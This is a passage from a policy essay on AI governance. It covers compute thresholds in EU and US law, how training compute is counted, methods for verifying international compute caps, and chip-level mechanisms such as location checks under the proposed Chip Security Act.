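So choosing the number took some calculation, since somebody had to estimate roughly how much compute GPT-4 had used. But none of these accounts links 10²⁵ operations to a particular danger, and a risk calculation would be unlikely to produce an exact power of ten. Experts who start from the danger don't agree on a number either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI treaties, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. Their limits differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

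The history of the lower European threshold is better documented. In spring 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a draft that set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²² FLOP (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The final guidelines raised it to 10²³. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of its reference models had used less than 10²³, but that academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it decided that the law was not meant for such models.

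At this stage the Commission took advice from a pool of technical experts at its Joint Research Centre. It wanted the threshold to match the compute that developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the formula, such a model reaches 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens. But the tenfold increase came from a judgement about whom the law should cover, which is a policy question. ML experts therefore have an advisory role in setting the number. Officials need to know roughly how much compute existing models used, and then decide how many developers to regulate.

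### What to include in the count

The simple formula can give a plausible but wrong answer if the person using it doesn't know how the model works. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into 6ND gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold. But V3 has a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model, about 37 billion parameters. Using that number gives the correct total, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of the threshold and one-eighteenth of the first estimate.

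Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, causes a different problem. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If the model produces *G* tokens and learns from *T* of them, the compute is roughly

C = 2NG + 6NT

If a model generates ten tokens during reinforcement learning for each one it learns from, training takes 26 operations per parameter for each token learned from, more than four times the six given by the formula 6ND. California's law expressly counts reinforcement learning, but a company could still get the total wrong if its lawyers relied on 6ND.

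Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. They may discard most of it, and it can be very hard to separate out the compute used to generate the part they kept. In distillation, a related method, a small model learns to imitate a large one. Training the small model may take little compute, although it inherits abilities that took a great deal of compute to develop. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the compute total for a distilled model has to include the original model's compute. The same applies to a quantised model, which stores the original's weights less precisely to save memory. This closes a loophole, but only if the developer knows or can estimate the original figure.

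Under the one-third rule for modified models, developers who can't estimate the original model's training compute use a third of 10²⁵ if that model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third line and presents this as support for innovation. However, removing a published model's safeguards takes so little compute that someone could do it without coming near the line. An ML adviser would see this gap quickly, though lawmakers might still accept it to avoid burdening thousands of small companies.

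Developers report all these totals themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls reliance on self-reported compute a common weakness of existing rules. In November 2026, a group of organisations including CeSIA, Segerie's think tank, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' compute claims (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Hands-on ML skill is decisive when calculating the compute used in a complicated training run. A generalist could get DeepSeek's total wrong by a factor of 18 and see no reason to ask for help. Hands-on skill matters less when a model has a conventional design and published figures. For example, an official with ML literacy and a calculator could check Llama's total in a minute.

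### Why a threshold goes out of date

A fixed threshold can become too low as chips get cheaper and investors put in more money. Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. A Commission spokesperson later told Out-Law that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were on course to pass it within months.

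The same threshold can also become too high, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. A developer who needed 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would then need about 6 × 10²³ by August 2026, after four halvings. The spokesperson cited DeepSeek as evidence that a company could reach the frontier with less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports thresholds, concludes that regulators need the power to revise them quickly.

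Some of the compute that makes a system capable is used after training, when a model reasons at length before answering or makes many attempts and chooses the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU threshold nor Biden's order covered this run-time compute. A single answer also uses very little compute compared with training. Producing a million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so it would take 47 million answers of that length to match the training run. Adding run-time compute to the total would therefore indicate little about what the model could do with one long answer. A legislator might instead try to convert run-time compute into an equivalent amount of training compute, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cautions that the conversion rate could vary from task to task.

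GPT-5 shows how these changes can change how models rank by training compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model had used about 100 times as much compute as the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, to continue the trend. Instead, OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A law that ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would therefore have treated GPT-5 as less of a concern than GPT-4.5.

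However, Epoch thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments, and that it would return to larger training runs once it learned how to scale up post-training. If Epoch is right, GPT-5 was a temporary exception. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that pretraining suited regulators because it needed huge, visible resources and gave roughly predictable results, and that regulators lose these advantages as developers find other ways to improve their models.

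### A cheap first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as an initial filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely. Defenders of thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger precisely. It is acceptable for the filter to catch some harmless models as long as the closer examination is fair and affordable. The Commission's guidelines accordingly let companies contest a classification, and they don't count a model trained only to transcribe speech as general-purpose, even if it used 10²⁴ FLOP.

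Regulating models that score too high on capability tests, the obvious alternative to a compute threshold, requires a finished model, good elicitation and agreement about scoring. A company would struggle to plan for legal duties that depended on a score as unsettled as METR's for Sol. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that evaluations can't cover every risk from an advanced system, so they shouldn't be the main trigger for regulation.

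Critics mostly object that compute thresholds miss some dangerous models, because an efficient developer can build one using less compute than the threshold. In Europe, someone then has to notice the model and make the case for designating it. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) accepts the need for a clear threshold, because a vague test with many parts would discourage innovation, but questions whether FLOP is the right unit. Researchers have proposed "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for improvements in algorithms. But someone would have to estimate those improvements, and the estimate would be open to dispute, so the legal rule would lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

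For now, the filter argument seems better, provided that regulators have a working way to catch what the filter misses. It is doubtful that the EU has one. The Commission put off work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models in 2026, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### Regulating the developer instead

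Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, whatever their particular models or uses. This would avoid some of the technical difficulty of compute thresholds, because the law could instead apply to companies above a set level of revenue or annual spending on AI research.

Under such a law, it would not matter that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a spending trigger would have covered OpenAI throughout. Nobody would have to decide how to count synthetic data or discarded attempts. Accountants already measure revenue, auditors check it, and companies that lie about it face established penalties.

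This approach would miss a start-up with rich backers and no product, which could train a dangerous model while earning nothing. A spending test would work better there, but it would miss a small company that had found a much cheaper method. It would also need rules on what counts as AI research, and companies would have a reason to book the costs elsewhere.

California and New York combine the two ideas, imposing the heaviest duties only on developers that pass the compute threshold *and* have revenue above $500 million. The New York legislature first passed a version that looked at a developer's spending on compute, and later amendments replaced this with California's revenue figure. The revenue test helps with only one kind of decay. As compute gets cheaper and more small companies reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the test protects them from the heaviest duties. But neither law covers a highly capable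 model that a giant company trains with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Requiring only one of the two conditions would cover that company, but also many large companies that do nothing risky with AI.

Choosing the trigger seems to require ML experts only as advisers. The proposal by Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, avoids several problems that engineers had been trying to solve with better ways of counting compute. Lawmakers would still want someone who follows ML research to tell them whether compute, revenue or spending is likely to track dangerous capabilities in a few years.

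### Thresholds for chips

American export controls had a similar problem earlier, and officials responded faster. In October 2022, the United States limited sales to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia altered its A100 chip to escape the limit. The new version, the A800, kept the same processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

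In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange condition, so processing performance alone could bring a chip under the controls. It also began to consider performance per unit of chip area, so that customers couldn't get around the rule by combining many smaller chips.

A chip engineer or a lawyer might have foreseen the A800. But predicting how little its slower connections between chips would hurt customers took someone who had trained models across many chips and knew that software can hide the delay by doing calculations while data is in transit. DeepSeek later trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed in the same way. Officials may also have foreseen the A800 and accepted it, since they had reasons to limit the damage to American sales.

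The new metric also left a gap, because the 2023 rule didn't limit memory speed, which matters a lot when a model is producing long answers. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 for processing performance, just below a second limit of 2,400, but it could read its memory faster than an H100. ML researchers who saw run-time compute becoming important were well placed to warn about this, probably better placed than most chip engineers.

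### Revising the number

The United States took a year to change its chip metric. The EU can also act without a new law, because Article 51 lets the Commission update the AI threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't need full parliamentary approval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Article 51 has no formula for updating the threshold, and relays a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

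The Commission has had plenty of technical advice on the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Bengio and other experts supported a revision, together with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. In June it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement, and the panel can alert it to risky models below the threshold. *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September.

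ML experts have an advisory role in revising a compute threshold. They need to track what models can do at each level of compute, because officials would make worse decisions without that information. But the experts who called the EU's threshold outdated could not change it, and raising it would benefit some companies regardless of what their models could do. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer count as a systemic risk unless the Commission designated it. The remaining work is mostly political, because officials in Brussels have to choose a new number and defend it both to governments that want lighter rules and to campaigners who would see a higher threshold as a retreat.

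## Verifying international agreements on AI

A government that doubts a rival government's compute total cannot demand the records or go to court, as a regulator can with a company. An international limit on training therefore works only if each side can independently verify the other's compliance.

Suppose two rival states promise that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would have to find out how large each training run was, which is hard, but they wouldn't have to judge whether a model is safe. Some real proposals are more complicated. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes a treaty in which developers above a compute threshold would face rigorous oversight, with audits of their models, information security and governance practices.

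### What inspectors have to establish

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) names three things that would help in checking a limit on AI development: where the AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. Checking a cap on size requires only the first two. Under the framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), each state declares its large data centres and what it used them for. Inspectors then confirm that the declared work happened as described and obeyed the rule, that the declared sites did nothing else, and that no large site is missing from the list.

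| Question | Main methods | Skill the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the declared chips? | Chip registry, site visits, cameras | Inspection practice |
| Did they do the declared work? | Saved checkpoints that inspectors partly re-run | ML, with cryptography and hardware security to protect secrets |
| Did they do anything else? | Network taps, power meters | ML and chip engineering |
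| Is there a hidden site? | Tracking chips from the factory, satellites, whistleblowers, spies | Intelligence and supply-chain work |

A party that wants to cheat has to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors have a 95% chance of spotting a false record but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden site, the party would do better to build a hidden site than to falsify its records.

### Shavit's scheme

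Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, laid out the scheme on which much later work builds. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the piece of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same one.
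2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model's weights saved at intervals.
3. Governments track each chip from the factory to its owner, so that inspectors know which chips exist.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for tampering, collect the hashes and ask the developer for the transcript that explains each one.

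The number of chips to inspect follows from a short formula. If a share *q* of an owner's chips hold evidence of an illegal run, then to catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors need to examine at least

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips. Evidence from the first 10²⁵ operations proves nothing, because the developer could have stopped there, so Shavit's guarantee covers runs of at least twice the limit. The illegal second half, over 30 days, would occupy about 3,900 Nvidia H100s at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of them would have saved at least one. For an owner with 100,000 chips, *q* is then about 3.7%, and inspecting 62 chips a month gives a 90% chance of catching the run.

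Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to enforce a similar limit worldwide. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021. The estimate may already be too low. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but Baker and colleagues cite a study reporting that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. The workload rises in proportion to the number of chips, and a cap ten times higher would cut it to about a tenth.

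The inspection visits themselves take little or no ML skill. An inspector compares serial numbers, looks for broken seals and checks that nobody has swapped a chip. Nuclear inspectors already use tamper-evident cameras, check building plans for hidden rooms, and read instruments on site while the host's staff watch. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the IAEA's tools one by one to examine how they might apply to AI governance. An experienced nuclear inspector would probably do this job better than an ML researcher.

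### Re-running part of the record

Inspectors also have to know whether a transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit adapts "proof of learning", a method other researchers devised to show who trained a model. Inspectors choose two neighbouring checkpoints, load the earlier one, train it on the recorded data with the recorded settings, and compare the result with the later one. Even honest repetitions differ slightly because of hardware noise, so the segment passes if the difference is below an agreed tolerance.

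No developer would hand its weights and data to a rival state, so the re-run takes place on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks. The developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of its transcript. It later loads the real files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports whether they passed. Because the developer has already committed to the hashes, it can't rewrite a segment after learning that inspectors have chosen it. Cryptographers and hardware security specialists have to design this arrangement so that the cluster neither leaks the developer's files nor gives the inspectors false results.

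Inspectors can get good results from a small sample. If 5% of the segments are false and they check 60 at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Sixty checks work about as well for a record of a million segments as for one of ten thousand. But the calculation depends on several assumptions that a cheater would try to violate.

The 95% chance of catching a cheat with 60 checks assumes that 5% of the segments are false and that a re-run always exposes a false one. If re-runs expose only half of the false segments, the chance falls to 78%. A careful cheat would also falsify far fewer than 5%. If only 0.5% are false, 60 checks succeed 26% of the time, and inspectors need about 600 to get back to 95%. Baker and colleagues describe a "glue-ing" attack, in which a developer joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one, so that only the joins are false.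 If there is one join among 10,000 segments, 60 random checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it, so inspectors need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

With a cap on size, a cheat would be more tempted to cut a run up. A developer could report a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as four legal runs, each "starting" from the weights that the last one produced. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights made by a known generator, which inspectors can reproduce. (Legitimate fine-tuning would need a separate rule, such as adding the original model's compute to the total.)

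Some forgeries would pass even if every segment of the training run were re-run. A developer might submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of a disguised data file, and every segment would then reproduce perfectly, however many were checked. Someone has to read the code to see that it does no training. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to follow the standard structure of a training program, which leaves fewer places to hide the copying.

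Another defence is to make the developer train on its data in a verifiably random order, which defeats any forgery that depends on an arranged sequence. But this doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments.

Honest developers could also fail the test. If noise makes 1% of genuine segments fall outside the tolerance, 60 checks would produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time. A treaty therefore needs a procedure for doubtful results. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then moving on, if necessary, to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the chips.

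Designing the re-run depends on hands-on ML skill. A generalist can follow the sampling arithmetic and a statistician can improve it, but neither would know how much noise is normal or how someone might fake a checkpoint. Because a successful forgery looks like a genuine record, the generalist wouldn't know to consult an adviser.

Much the same method works for inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions. Inspectors re-run a random sample of past prompts and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues think that developers could remove most of the hardware noise from inference at low cost, which would allow a closer comparison. The state would have to store users' prompts, though, which creates a privacy problem. Inspectors need to check inference even under a cap that covers only training, because a state can claim that chips it used for training were serving customers.

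### Watching the cables and the power

A record may be accurate but incomplete. One way to look for work that the record leaves out is a network tap, which copies some of the data passing between chips or servers. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so the amount of traffic is a clue to what they are doing.

The volume of data is a serious obstacle. A tap between servers might intercept 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Taps between individual chips would intercept more data, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced parts to accommodate them. The traffic may also be encrypted. Baker and colleagues list another problem as unsolved, which is how to prove from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

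*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. This addresses only part of the problem, because inspectors would still have to compare the fingerprints with the declared work, and the method doesn't detect undeclared chips.

Power meters are simpler to install. They can show how many hours the chips were active, and inspectors then work out how many of those hours the declared work explains:

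chip-hours explained = declared operations / (top speed per hour × efficiency)

Efficiency here is the fraction of top speed that the chips achieve. In one example, a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs without a break for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer declares one training run of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% efficiency, the run needed about 6.9 million chip-hours, which accounts for almost all of the total. But if the engineers secretly reached 50%, it needed only 5.6 million. The other 1.6 million would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden training. If this continued for four months, the hidden run would exceed the cap.

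Inspectors could assume 50% utilization to be safe, but an honest developer who managed only 40% would then appear to be hiding a fifth of its chip time. Someone therefore has to estimate what utilization a good team could have achieved with that model on those chips. Baker and colleagues expect AI companies to have much of the relevant expertise, because their engineers work on efficiency to save money. Hands-on ML skill is decisive here too, specifically skill in making large training runs faster rather than in inventing new models.

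Power use is also weak evidence of what kind of work the chips did. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, a meter alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study has measured how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. Software that classifies workloads from several signals does better, but it becomes less accurate when a developer splits training across several providers. The other signals can be ordinary ones. For example, an accountant would be suspicious if a leading AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

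### Hidden sites and the people who know about them

None of these checks covers a data centre that inspectors don't know about. The most direct remedy is to count chips as they leave the factory. In 2023, according to Shavit, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features small enough for efficient training. Governments could film key machines in these plants and hold each owner in turn responsible for any chips that vanish. Older chips are harder to track because their owners bought them before anyone kept a register.

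Export controls give governments a reason to solve this problem now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers ways to check where exported chips are and how their owners use them, including timing a chip's replies to trusted servers and comparing its declared use with the owner's line of business. It presents export enforcement as a chance to test methods that a later AI agreement might need.

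Satellites can look for large buildings and waste heat, but a state might put a data centre underground or spread its chips over many small sites. Either approach would require more people to keep the secret. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose any kind of violation.

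OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94%. With ten carefully chosen insiders, that chance would be under 10%. A government that intended to cheat would therefore tell as few people as possible and watch them closely. It may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

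Whistleblower programmes and national spy agencies can both help verify an agreement, and both need ML experts only as advisers. A whistleblower programme has to protect people whose own government may be watching them. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit doesn't mark anyone out as an informer. The people who run the programme need experience with frightened sources, and ML advisers can tell them which questions would expose a false account of a training run. Spy agencies need less cooperation from the country being monitored, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them rather than through its own work.

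### Whether the methods are ready

Segerie thinks basic verification methods are already good enough to start with, and argues that political will is the scarcer resource. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also holds that rules on AI development can be verified, and cites the trust that verification built in nuclear agreements. Scher's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (MIRI, 2024) aims to show how countries could check each other's claims in practice.

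Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could, with little preparation, provide some assurance, though nobody knows how much. They also think states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend running small pilots, then having world-class experts attack the designs, and only then starting mass production. A precise system might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be much cheaper but would produce larger errors. Shavit also warned that there might be "a long way to go" before transcripts were both efficient to check and hard to fake.

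Others conclude that work on verification should begin at once because it isn't finished. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that governments should slow the riskiest AI research, but they want the United States to speed up work on verification so that the country has the option. They say their preferred way of slowing down would be impossible without preparation now.

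Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems on their list were getting little or no attention as of early 2025. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices that would monitor AI chips, and another $2–10 million expected for related hardware. They say that experience in computer security research would be especially useful, because the task is to build things that a clever opponent can't fool. Yet several of the security experts they interviewed found the problem unfamiliar. A security engineer can usually trust somebody, such as the chip's manufacturer, but here a government might order the manufacturer, the cloud company and the developer to cheat together.

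The cautious side has the better case if the cheater is a determined state. Segerie's view is more plausible for an agreement that starts with modest aims, such as having states exchange declarations and warn each other of very large runs. Site visits, chip counts, meters and whistleblowers would make cheating on that agreement riskier and more expensive, even if a skilled government could still get away with it. The same tools would be a weak basis for a tight cap between rivals who each believed a secret run could decide a war.

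### Whether better methods would change what states sign

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* stresses that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which required intrusive inspection.

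This history gives some support to people who want better methods first. The limits of seismology seem to have influenced what the treaty covered, and a more reliable instrument might have narrowed the gap between the two sides, although they also disagreed about other things. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly write that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it.

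A good verification method doesn't give a state a reason to sign. War on the Rocks considers a treaty between the United States and China that would require both to declare large training runs in advance. Both might welcome the warning if neither expected a short lead to last. But if the leading country thought its advantage could become permanent and decisive, it would have no incentive to accept monitoring, however well the monitoring worked.

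Secrecy could also hinder verification. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to reveal secrets. War on the Rocks gives a less hopeful view, because better analysis helps inspectors detect cheating but also lets them infer more about everything else they see. If a government limits what they see, some doubt remains, and opponents at home can use that doubt to demand more inspections.

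Nuclear arms control is some evidence that states pay for verification once they want an agreement. Inspectors have had decades to improve their methods since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Under the START treaties, Russia let Americans inspect its missiles at random because it wanted to know that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The grants that Baker and colleagues mention for AI verification came from philanthropic funders, which suggests that demand from governments was still weak in early 2025. Export controls may increase that demand sooner than a treaty would, because a government that wants to stop chip smuggling needs to track chips even without an agreement.

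Negotiators on AI will probably have to bargain over the number of checks, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they disagreed over whether a nuclear test ban should allow seven inspections a year or three. A statistician can tell them that cutting the number of checks from 60 to 30 lowers the chance of catching a developer that falsifies 5% of its training segments from 95% to 79%. An ML engineer can tell them whether re-running a false segment would expose it. The negotiators still have to decide whether 79% is enough and persuade their legislatures to accept it.

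## Hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips

Some of the checks that inspectors do could be built into the chips. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to an AI chip that helps enforce or verify a rule, for example by showing remotely whether the chip is still in the country its owner named. The United States is close to passing a bill that would require a check of this kind on the AI chips it exports, though the bill would also accept human inspectors.

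| Mechanism | How it works | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip answers messages from servers in known places | Owners track their own chips; checks based on signal delay are prototypes |
| Usage reporting | The chip keeps a signed count of the work it does | Chips report temperature and power; a count that a dishonest owner can't falsify is a design on paper |
| Expiring licence | The chip slows or stops unless its owner keeps loading new permits | Design on paper |
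| Limit on linking | The chip exchanges data at full speed only with a small, fixed group of others | Design on paper, though Nvidia has sold chips with slower links |
| Tamper resistance | The chip hides its secret keys, rejects unapproved firmware and reacts if someone opens it | Partly in use; unproven against a government that has the chip in its own laboratory |

Location tracking is the most mature of these mechanisms. Google already tracks its in-house AI chips for security, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. But Google owns the chips and the buildings they sit in, so its tracking doesn't have to work against an owner who wants to hide where a chip is, as a check on smuggling would.

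An expiring licence would work like a prepaid electricity meter. The authority would sign a file that lets one chip run for, say, 1,000 hours. The chip would check the signature, count down the hours and stop working when they run out, until its owner loads a new file. A smuggled chip would therefore stop when its licence ran out, even if nobody found it.

Limiting how many chips can be linked at full speed would make very large training runs impractical without affecting small jobs. Suppose each chip could link at full speed with only 255 others, and each had a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved 40% of it. A group of 256 chips would need about 31 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

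All of these mechanisms depend on tamper resistance, because an owner who can rewrite the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) can switch them off. Someone could also sabotage a chip before it leaves the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single countermeasure is enough and recommends combining several, with the strongest reserved for the most critical chips.

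### Locating a chip by signal delay

A landmark server is a trusted computer whose position the inspectors know. It sends a message to a chip and measures the time *t* until the reply arrives. The signal has to travel there and back, and nothing travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* can be no more than

d = c × t / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer, because a smuggler might build a radio link that beats fibre. The server times both ends with its own clock, so nobody gains anything by tampering with the chip's.

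The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Hainan or on the mainland beyond it. Ruling out the mainland is much harder for chips in Taiwan, because the strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A server on the Taiwanese coast there would have to receive a reply in under 0.9 milliseconds, and the chip could take that long just to compute its answer.

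Someone lying about a chip's location can add delay to its replies but can't remove the delay caused by distance. As the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out, adding delay enlarges the area where the chip might be, and an area that is too large or includes a hostile country is itself suspicious. Congestion or indirect cable routes can also slow replies from chips whose locations are reported honestly, so inspectors would send many messages and keep the fastest reply.

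Verifiers might also want to subtract the time the chip spends computing its answer, but doing so is risky. If they subtract 4 milliseconds from a 10-millisecond reply, they will conclude that the chip is within 900 km. If a smuggler had cut the computing time to 1 millisecond, the chip could be up to 1,350 km away.

*Chip Wall* (Shao 2026), a law student's note, sorts methods of locating a chip by whether they rely on the chip's own report, the layout of the network or its delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a comparison of several methods by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, finds that measuring delay is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. IAPS thinks a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

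### Why the chip needs a secret key

A short delay shows only that something nearby answered. A smuggler could leave a laptop in Singapore to reply while the chips ran in Shanghai. To prevent this, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. A recorded answer won't work because the number changes every time. The laptop could forward the number to the chip in Shanghai and wait for the signature, but the round trip would add at least 25 milliseconds.

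But if someone extracts the key and copies it to the laptop, the smuggled chip will appear to be in Singapore for as long as the laptop stays there. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticised the 2025 draft of the American bill for not specifying how to verify location if an attacker compromises the protected part of the chip.

Other methods of cheating don't involve the key. For example, a smuggler could bribe whoever runs the landmark server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also warns that delay checks reveal little during shipping and storage, because a chip in a crate can't respond. A Chinese company could also rent chips in Malaysia, which would pass every location check because they never leave the country. The Commerce Department has separate rules on such remote access.

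### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to put these ideas into law is the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea (2026).

The committee's text would require exporters to secure every advanced AI chip they send abroad with a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The clearest list of options is in a June version that the bill's House sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill:

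- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic attestations, in which an American company or another body that the Commerce Department trusts confirms that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by "ping", a message to which the chip replies, through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method, or mixture of methods, that the department thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

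The department would choose among these. It would have one year from enactment to impose the requirement and to issue a rule making companies report failed checks and signs of tampering. It would have two years to assess better mechanisms and up to two more to require them. The strongest protections might therefore arrive four years after the law, and the department could decide not to require them at all.

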